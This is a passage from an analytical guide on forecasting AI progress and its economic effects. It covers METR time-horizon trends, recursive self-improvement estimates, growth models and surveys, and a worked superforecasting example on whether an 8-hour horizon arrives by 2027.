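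The argument also works better for some trends than others. Chip makers and AI companies gain a lot by replacing an exhausted driver, so their trends may outlast any particular method. Couples had no such reason to keep world population growth accelerating. If a forecaster can only say that a driver must run out someday, she should probably stay close to the trend. She has a much better case for departing from it once the driver's own growth has started to slow.

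### Reasoning training as a new driver

Training models to reason is a fairly clear example of a new driver in AI. Until late 2024, companies mostly trained language models to predict text and to give answers that people liked. Starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, they also had models attempt many problems with checkable answers and strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers, which is a form of reinforcement learning. Models trained this way can also get better results on hard problems by reasoning for longer.

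AI progress roughly doubled in speed in April 2024, as measured on the combined scale of Ho and colleagues. If reasoning training were the only change, it would account for about half of the new rate. If it stopped contributing, the doubling time of METR's time horizons would return from about 100 days to about 195.

The estimated break came five months before o1-preview, so the dates match only roughly. This isn't a serious objection, since fitting two connected lines to a series that jumps and then grows faster will place the bend before the jump. A better test would be to follow models trained without the new method. If they stay on the old line, reasoning training is probably responsible for the faster growth, but if they speed up too, something else has changed as well.

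A made-up case shows how this driver could weaken, as Kokotajlo suspects it will. Suppose reasoning training uses 1% of a company's training computing power and grows 100-fold a year, while the total grows 4.5-fold a year, about the rate since 2010. After 18 months, reasoning training would use all of that computing power and could then grow only 4.5-fold a year. The early sign would be a rising share of computing power going to this kind of training. Companies publish little about that share, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the figures they would most like to see.

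### AI research as a feedback loop

AI companies also use AI to do part of their own research. If better AI speeds up the work that produces the next model, this creates a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement. The next table lists several measures of it that the companies have published. The first row comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and the rest come from a collection by Cunningham and colleagues.

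| Company | Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code written by Claude | From under 5% to 80% |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | Staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | About 4-fold with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models of 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview |
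| OpenAI | Share of research computing power used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |

Most of these figures describe how much AI the companies use, which is easier to measure than how much faster they make progress. Engineers can add eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries. People also judge their own productivity poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase must have started from 1% or less, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running AI for research is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

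Anthropic judged that its pace of progress had not doubled for a sustained period. The range around METR's later estimate of 1.9 includes a doubling, but a faster pace does not by itself show that a self-amplifying loop is responsible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that progress can be rapid without such a loop, and that a loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

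Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the factors multiply to less than 1, growth gradually fades without more outside inputs, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find and AI does not speed up research enough to compensate.

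They estimate the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose points are much smaller than the units of Ho and colleagues' original scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 (one unit of natural logarithm) raises the index by about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

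To see whether it does, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was current, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If the effect had since reached the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9%, to productivity. The product of the three factors would then be 1 × (ln 4)/16 × 6.5 = 0.56.

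The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. The table shows the strength of the loop under both rates, assuming research effort still triples.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
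| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop's strength passes 1 only if both the productivity gain and the algorithmic progress are at the high end. Even then, the calculation probably overstates the loop's strength, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the 9% is an average, and the effect per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have been worth 19%, enough for the loop's strength to pass 1.

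A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still make the trend much steeper. At a strength of 0.56, an improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 including the original. If that strength stayed constant, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone could make it, but it would not keep accelerating. On a chart, this would look the same as the effect of any other lasting new driver. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic could therefore come from a loop that cannot sustain itself, or from causes unrelated to a loop.

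The loop's strength might also pass 1 and then fall. Suppose training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 100 to 55, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts. They also think AI may improve at research tasks with easily checked results before it improves at most other work. Progress inside AI companies might then accelerate rapidly with little effect outside them.

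Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call its estimates very loose and a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as AI becomes more capable. They also don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The early sign of one would be a rise in the research gained from each additional point of capability, preferably measured in experiments rather than by asking staff.

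### Chips, power and pauses

Shortages of chips and electricity could hold back both the ordinary trend and the feedback loop. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other work besides final training runs, so AI researchers who produce many more ideas may have to wait for chips to test them. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If a training run used 5% of the world's chips, later runs could keep growing at that rate for almost ten years before one needed them all.

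Electricity supply and politics may matter sooner. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects. A forecaster can watch construction and chip deliveries for signs of a slowdown before it affects new models.

An economic loop also works against these shortages. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that this loop and the research loop can together produce explosive growth even if neither would do so alone. In one of their simulations, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years. Scarce electricity or local opposition could weaken the economic loop by reducing how much computing power money can buy.

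The training pauses of 2026 slowed progress in a different way. A pause causes a delay, but if work then resumes at the old rate, the slope of the trend does not change. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a two-week pause leaves it about 10% lower at any later date than it would have been. A lasting 20% cut in the growth rate would leave it about 68% lower after two years.

An announced pause is close to one of Meehl's broken legs, because it is a known fact that directly affects when the next model will appear. It justifies changing the forecast for that company's next release, but it justifies a lower long-term slope only if the company also changes how it works, for example by running slower safety checks on every later model, or if other companies pause too.

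## Whether AI will raise the growth rate of the economy

Faster progress in AI does not necessarily mean faster economic growth. Forecasts of American growth over the next 10 to 15 years range from about 2% a year, the long-term average, to 15% or more. The table shows how an economy that now produces 100 would grow at three rates in that range.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Output after 15 years |
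|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 years | 135 |
| 4.5% | 15.7 years | 194 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 418 |

Much of the dispute is about which trend to treat as the default. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. A forecaster who starts from that trend needs a strong reason to predict a different rate. Tamay Besiroglu, who studies the economics of AI, uses a much longer record in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. He argues that growth probably sped up with farming and again with industry, so acceleration is "something of a historical norm". He also points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. That precedent is weaker, because those countries could copy existing technology.

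Both records are accurate, and they conflict only if the old acceleration could resume. Growth probably stopped accelerating because richer families had fewer children. Until then, higher output had supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Forecasters have to judge whether AI could restart this feedback loop.

### How AI could restart the old feedback

The best-known argument that AI could raise the growth rate is Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and asks whether it could happen by 2100. He doesn't think economists have good enough grounds to rule it out by forecasting 3% growth until then.

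The argument starts from a standard model in which output is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*),

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *α* is between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is 0.4. Doubling the capital while labour stays the same raises output by only 32%. A second doubling adds another 32% but costs twice as much, so investment alone brings smaller and smaller returns. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, and any improvement in technology comes on top. In Davidson's account this was possible for most of the past 10,000 years, until more output stopped bringing more workers.

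If AI could do the work of people, firms could buy more workers in the same way that they buy machines. Output would then depend on a single stock *X*, which includes the computers and robots that do the work:

*Y* = *A* × *X*.

If the economy invests a share *i* of its output and a share *d* of the stock wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *i* × *A* − *d*. If *A* is 0.4, *i* is 25% and *d* is 5%, the stock grows 5% a year. If better technology also raises *A* by 2% a year, output grows about 7%. After 20 years at that rate of improvement, the stock grows almost 10% a year and output about 12%. Growth accelerates because each improvement in *A* also lets the economy build machines faster. If some of the AI workers do research, technology improves faster too. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI automates both production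 and research, where growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) added two other reasons to expect a burst of growth. The AI workforce could expand much faster than a human population, and automating many tasks within a few years would raise output a lot over that period. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should yet be very confident of it.

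The made-up economy above starts at 7%, so full automation would not guarantee growth of 30%. Whether growth gets that high depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the upper limit on growth from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries most important for copying itself. It would grow more slowly if it also had to produce what people want to consume.

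Rapid growth may not require full automation. In Epoch AI's GATE model, yearly growth can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% requires AI to do 50 to 70% of these tasks. Epoch AI was surprised by how quickly this happens in the model.

All of these calculations describe an economy that nobody has observed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes the work of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu as useful thought experiments with limited methods. That seems fair, though a forecast of 2% growth in a world with such AI would also be a guess.

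### Why growth may stay below 10%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) respond to forecasts by AI company staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could raise growth to 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, has written of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, although two doublings over the decade would need only 15%.

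Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding and expect this to continue, but they consider economic growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. Their baseline is more than double the American average of the past 150 years, so they and Amodei both forecast a large break from the trend but disagree about its size.

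Their first reason is that they expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. A delay lowers the growth rate even if the eventual gain is the same. If AI ends up making the economy 50% larger, it adds 4.1 percentage points to annual growth if the gain takes ten years, but only 1.4 points if it takes 30. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the delay between electricity's arrival and its effect on productivity at about 30 years.

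Tasks that AI cannot speed up would also hold growth back. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks weak links. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But the tasks left to people then take up a growing share of total cost.

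A simple formula shows the effect. If the economy needs all its products in fixed proportions, AI affects a share *s* of total costs, and it makes that work *k* times as productive, then output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

| Share of costs AI affects | Twice as productive | Ten times as productive | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
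| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.0 |

If AI did half of all work instantly and at no cost, output would only double, which adds 4.7 points a year to growth if it takes 15 years. To raise growth from 2% to 4.5% for 15 years, AI would have to eliminate about 30% of costs. To raise it to 10%, AI would have to eliminate about 68%, including the cost of a lot of physical work. The formula probably underestimates growth, because it leaves out extra investment, faster research, and people buying more of whatever becomes cheap. But on these assumptions, GATE's 20% growth with 30% of tasks automated could not last long unless automation kept spreading, because automating 30% of costs raises output by at most 43%, which is about two years of such growth.

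Computing is the main historical example of a weak-link economy. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted that the American economy would just keep growing 2% a year. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that in the late 1960s more people were going to university, computers were helping to design better computers, and the internet was on the way. An economist could reasonably have forecast that growth would double, but it slumped after 1970.

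These examples are good evidence that one very fast trend can leave total growth unchanged. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly every task, because people still did most of the work around computers. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and expects weak links to slow the acceleration. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey raises two objections to the model of Jones and Tonetti. The model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent AI research that improves AI. Jones and Tonetti also set its constants from more than 40 years of data, and AI may have changed them in the last few years.

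Even a large gain in growth may be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raised productivity growth only while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The paper contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo and the microscope, which stand for technologies with longer-lasting effects. On this view, AI would have to keep improving other products or speed up research to raise growth for more than a few decades.

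The same distinction matters when reading forecasts that sound modest. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford academic's article in The Korea Times, argues that AI will do little for care work, construction or hospitality but will bring larger gains in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American economy. By its calculation, total output would rise by "only 20 percent" if AI doubled productivity in those sectors. Spread over ten years, that rise would add 1.8 percentage points a year, enough to lift American growth from 2% to nearly 4%. With the fixed proportions used above, the total gain would be 11%, or about one percentage point a year.

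### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a takeoff in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His central question was how easily information technology can replace other things that people buy and other inputs that firms use. If people can easily replace other goods with information goods, they should spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. For example, if the price of computing halves, spending on it rises only if people buy more than twice as much. If firms can easily replace other inputs with information technology, capital's share of income should rise and productivity should grow faster. Nordhaus checked signs like these in American data and concluded that a singularity was not near.

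His data predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about language models. But a rough version of his test is still useful for checking other people's forecasts. Labour received 55.5% of American output in 2025. In a 2026 survey, economists expected that share to fall to 50% by 2050, or to 45% if AI advances rapidly. If it kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach zero after about 250 years in the first case and 130 in the second. The decline could speed up, but economists who forecast a labour share of 45% in 2050 evidently don't expect AI to have replaced most human work by then.

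### A survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

These figures come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave a forecast that took everything into account, then conditional forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

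- In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An AI ability counts in the scenarios only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenarios don't specify how widely firms use AI. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%.

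The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in American output. It combines the two groups of AI experts, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their results.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
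| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' main forecast of 2.5% growth is somewhat optimistic compared with those of government agencies and private forecasters, who typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. But American output grew 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, so the groups are forecasting little more than a continuation of recent growth. For the rapid scenario, experts forecast growth of around 4%, about the rate of the boom from 1951 to 1973.

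A person's overall forecast should equal the average of her conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. The economists' medians were 2.0% for the slow scenario, 2.6% for the moderate one and 3.3% for the rapid one, and

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5.

Economists' growth forecast is low more because they doubt that very capable AI would greatly raise growth than because they doubt that AI will become very capable. Their forecast would rise only to 3.3% if they became certain of rapid AI progress, but to 4.1% if they kept their probabilities and thought rapid progress would bring 15% growth.

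Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by breaking down the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for more than 80% of it. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3%. Some of the 16% may come from respondents who pictured different kinds of AI within the same scenario. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey.

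The economists most often explained their forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Delay is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a less convincing reason to expect growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, 15 to 20 years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. For that later period, they expect labour productivity to grow 4% a year, twice the current rate. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, which would make total output grow more slowly than output per worker. They are also much less certain about that period. Their median 90th-percentile forecast for growth is 7%, and the AI experts' is 9.3%.

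### Why AI company staff and economists differ

The economist Tom Cunningham explains the split differently. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth. The next table shows five, by Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and Epoch AI.

| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Assumption about AI |
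|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 points | Affects about 10% of output now, perhaps 15% in two decades |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 points | Can do all tasks within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 points | Can do most tasks within 20 years, after enormous investment in computing |

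The numbers are only roughly comparable, because the first three concern productivity, the last two are total growth rates from models, and the forecasts don't all start in the same year. Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. But the ranking closely follows the share of work AI does in each forecast. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

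The agreement among the low forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and an IMF study of Europe all assume that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of the tasks that AI could affect. A study for the European Central Bank also uses Acemoglu's method. If that method or that percentage is wrong, these forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction.

Cunningham and Karger's team may both be right, because they compared different things. The published forecasts differ mostly because they assume very different AI. Karger's team told everyone to imagine the same AI, so the remaining disagreement was about the economy. Their AI experts expected growth of only 3.7% by 2030 in the rapid scenario, far below Amodei's 10 to 15%. Either the sample missed the most confident people in the industry, or those people expect much more capable AI than the scenario describes.

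Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests a deeper cause, which is that the two sides may have started from different beliefs about how the world changes. The essay's writer shares the sceptics' view. It uses Cunningham's chart, which sorts forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". The two groups have stayed far apart even when they had incentives to agree.

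New evidence might not bring them closer to agreement. Suppose an economist gives explosive growth a 1% chance because nothing like it has happened in 150 years, and an AI researcher gives it 30% because AI's abilities have been doubling every few months. Both then see a result that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The economist should move to 3% and the researcher to 56%. Although they interpreted the evidence in the same way, the gap between their forecasts has grown from 29 points to 53. Their starting estimates differed because they extended different quantities over different periods, and neither choice follows from the data.

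Some of the people involved agreed a bet in August 2026, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per head, adjusted for inflation, grows at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner, so they would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. Their winnings would be worth less to them if everyone had suddenly become much richer, so they presumably think the chance is higher than that. Moll's side could accept the bet while thinking the chance was, say, 10%.

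### The data so far and what to watch by 2030

Output and productivity figures don't yet show a new trend. In May 2026, Bank of America put AI's effect at 0.1%, "a small aggregate effect relative to all the excitement around AI" (Fortune, 2026). But the bank expects an eventual productivity boom ten times as large. In October, Messer (2026) wrote in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the boom would not appear in the productivity data until companies used AI to build new things instead of cutting costs. These are opinions from a bank and a commentator. An effect of a few tenths of a point would also be hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

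Both sides would expect no boom yet if AI still does only a small part of all work, but the lack of one does count against forecasts of an immediate takeoff. One such forecast will soon be easy to check. In September 2026, Elon Musk guessed that AI would roughly double American growth to 4% in 2027, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

A single year of 4% growth would be weak evidence that AI had raised the growth rate, however, because building data centres adds to output immediately, whether or not the AI in them later makes anyone more productive. A forecaster should therefore watch productivity and labour's share of income as well as total output. The surveyed economists' forecasts provide benchmarks for around 2030.

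| Measure for the United States | Recent value | Overall forecast | If AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Working hours that use generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of electricity use | 1% | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Output growth is a poor way to tell the last two columns apart. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 points, a five-year average has a standard deviation of 0.9 points even when the trend hasn't changed, which is more than the 0.8-point gap between 2.5% and 3.3%. AI use at work should distinguish the columns sooner, though it measures adoption rather than AI's effect on output.

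Output is a much better test of the extreme forecasts, because ordinary fluctuations could hide a modest effect from AI but not an extreme one. *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, in the Financial Express, describes three scenarios that Anthropic has published for American output in 2030, none of which is a prediction. In 2025 prices, output reaches $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. These are 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% above a path without AI, so AI adds about 0.3, 1.6 or 5.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2025 and 2030. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. That scenario assumes that AI repeatedly improves itself and that businesses adopt it very quickly.

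Output can also leave out part of what changes. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that output works well for comparing countries today but is a weak guide to which of two technological futures is more prosperous. He thinks someone who learned in advance how output would grow over the next 20 years should often hope for the slower path. AI could therefore transform medicine or science without producing the growth that MacAskill is betting on.

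The most informative evidence would combine growth figures with a measure of what AI can do. If AI matches the rapid scenario by 2030 and businesses use it widely, but productivity still grows about 2% a year, the weak-link argument will look much stronger. If productivity growth passes 4% while people still do most tasks, the economists will have underestimated AI, and growth above 10% will deserve a higher probability than Moll and Imas give it. If AI falls well short of the rapid scenario, slow growth in 2030 will be little evidence for or against the feedback argument, which depends on AI being able to replace people.

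## Turning trends into probabilities as superforecasters do

A forecaster who has found several defensible trends still has to give one probability. Superforecasters usually get there in roughly these steps:

1. Define the question so that everyone will agree on the answer.
2. Find several reference classes.
3. Make a first-pass forecast.
4. List specific reasons to depart from it.
5. Weight the rival trends.
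6. Combine the result with other people's forecasts.
7. Update in small steps as news arrives.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. The steps are easiest to follow on a single question: will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours by the end of 2027? In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Defining the question

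Nobody can score a vague forecast, and people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere mentions a colleague who knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Even computing power per dollar is ambiguous, since some people count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two. Precise definitions take a lot of work, and they are useful mainly because they make forecasts possible to score, not because they have been shown to improve accuracy.

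The 8-hour question needs a rule for which estimate counts, because the method affects the result. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones, models' estimated horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If 80% horizons rose as much, this change alone would provide between a quarter and two-fifths of the growth needed to reach 8 hours. We will count METR's main published estimate, whatever tasks it uses, unless METR calls it unreliable.

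A similar question about real work would need a very different forecast. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate how long a task AI can complete with 80% success in the companies' own work. The estimate is about nine minutes at Google and, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Getting from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, so even if the length doubled every four months from October 2026, it would not reach 8 hours until June 2028.

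The same company's data also support an earlier date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If we convert these percentages to log-odds, as we did for the test scores, and extend the line, the rate reaches 80% in September 2027. But that assumes 80% is attainable, which it may not be if many of the tasks are ambiguous or impossible. A forecaster who says yes to the METR question should therefore make clear that the answer isn't a forecast about AI research.

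### Reference classes and the first-pass forecast

The Good Judgment Project trained forecasters to look for reference classes, but it also taught them several other things, so the training's success doesn't show how much this step contributed.

It often helps to break a question into parts that have their own base rates. In *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, Steinhardt divided the ways Biden might fail to finish his term into natural death (10.5%), assassination (3.5%), and resignation, impeachment or the end of the presidency itself (2%). These add up to 16%, which gave Biden an estimated 84% chance of finishing. The breakdown let Steinhardt allow for Biden's age and wealth, but he also had to guess the chance of assassination. Four presidents had been assassinated, but only one of them more than 288 days into a term, the point that Biden had reached. Counting all four suggested a 7% chance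 and counting only the one suggested 1.7%, so he chose 3.5%.

The 8-hour question depends on AI improving enough, no long pause getting in the way, and METR publishing a valid estimate. The first requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 480/186 = 2.58, or log₂ 2.58 = 1.37 doublings, in the 19.75 months between METR's estimate in early May 2026 and the end of 2027.

| Doubling time | Months needed | 8 hours reached | Horizon at end of 2027 | Chance of at least 8 hours |
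|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.5 | October 2026 | 95 hours | over 99% |
| 7 months | 9.6 | February 2027 | 22 hours | 93% |
| 12 months | 16.4 | September 2027 | 9.7 hours | 61% |
| No further growth | – | never | 3.1 hours | 9% |

All three growing trends reach 8 hours before the deadline, so a forecaster who chose any one of them would answer yes. The last column shows why she shouldn't always be confident. It assumes that the error in the forecast follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, which gives a probability of

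Φ(19.75/*d* − 1.37),

where *d* is the doubling time in months and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. One doubling is a guess. METR's usual interval for a single model corresponds to about half of that, and the starting value and the pace of progress are uncertain as well. On the 12-month trend, the horizon ends up only slightly above 8 hours, so a small error would change the answer.

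### Reasons to depart from the trend

In *The Inner Game of Forecasting*, a lecture in Steinhardt's course, Yan Zhang describes a trend as one "voice" among several. Someone forecasting a football match might extrapolate from a team's last four results, but the injury list often matters more. The research on adjustments described earlier suggests that a reason to depart from the trend should be specific and justify a substantial change.

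The best reason to expect faster progress is METR's study of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the speed-up there to AI as of October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months before. But such self-reports are unreliable, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

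There are also two reasons to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of companies' computing budgets. Also, some of the past growth may have been unusually easy. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models would have seemed to improve very fast as they crossed the easier range. But difficulty rises more regularly above 30 minutes, so this is mainly a reason not to rely on doubling times from the years when horizons were shorter.

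A pause would also delay progress. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown of frontier AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

Finally, METR might not publish a valid estimate even if AI is good enough. In the notes on its time-horizon chart, METR warns that it may skip some models or measure them long after release. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The longer tasks it added in November should make a valid estimate more likely.

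### Weighting the rival trends

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she combined two trends in January. The best model then had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but progress might have sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

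A four-month doubling time would have given about 49 hours, so Cotra's median was equivalent to giving the faster trend about a quarter of the weight on a logarithmic scale. She chose the median by judgment, and stating the weights makes such a choice easier to criticise.

For the 8-hour question, suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the four-month trend, 35% to the seven-month trend, 20% to the 12-month trend and 5% to no further growth. These weights are only an illustration. The chance that AI improves enough is then

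0.40 × 1.00 + 0.35 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 85%.

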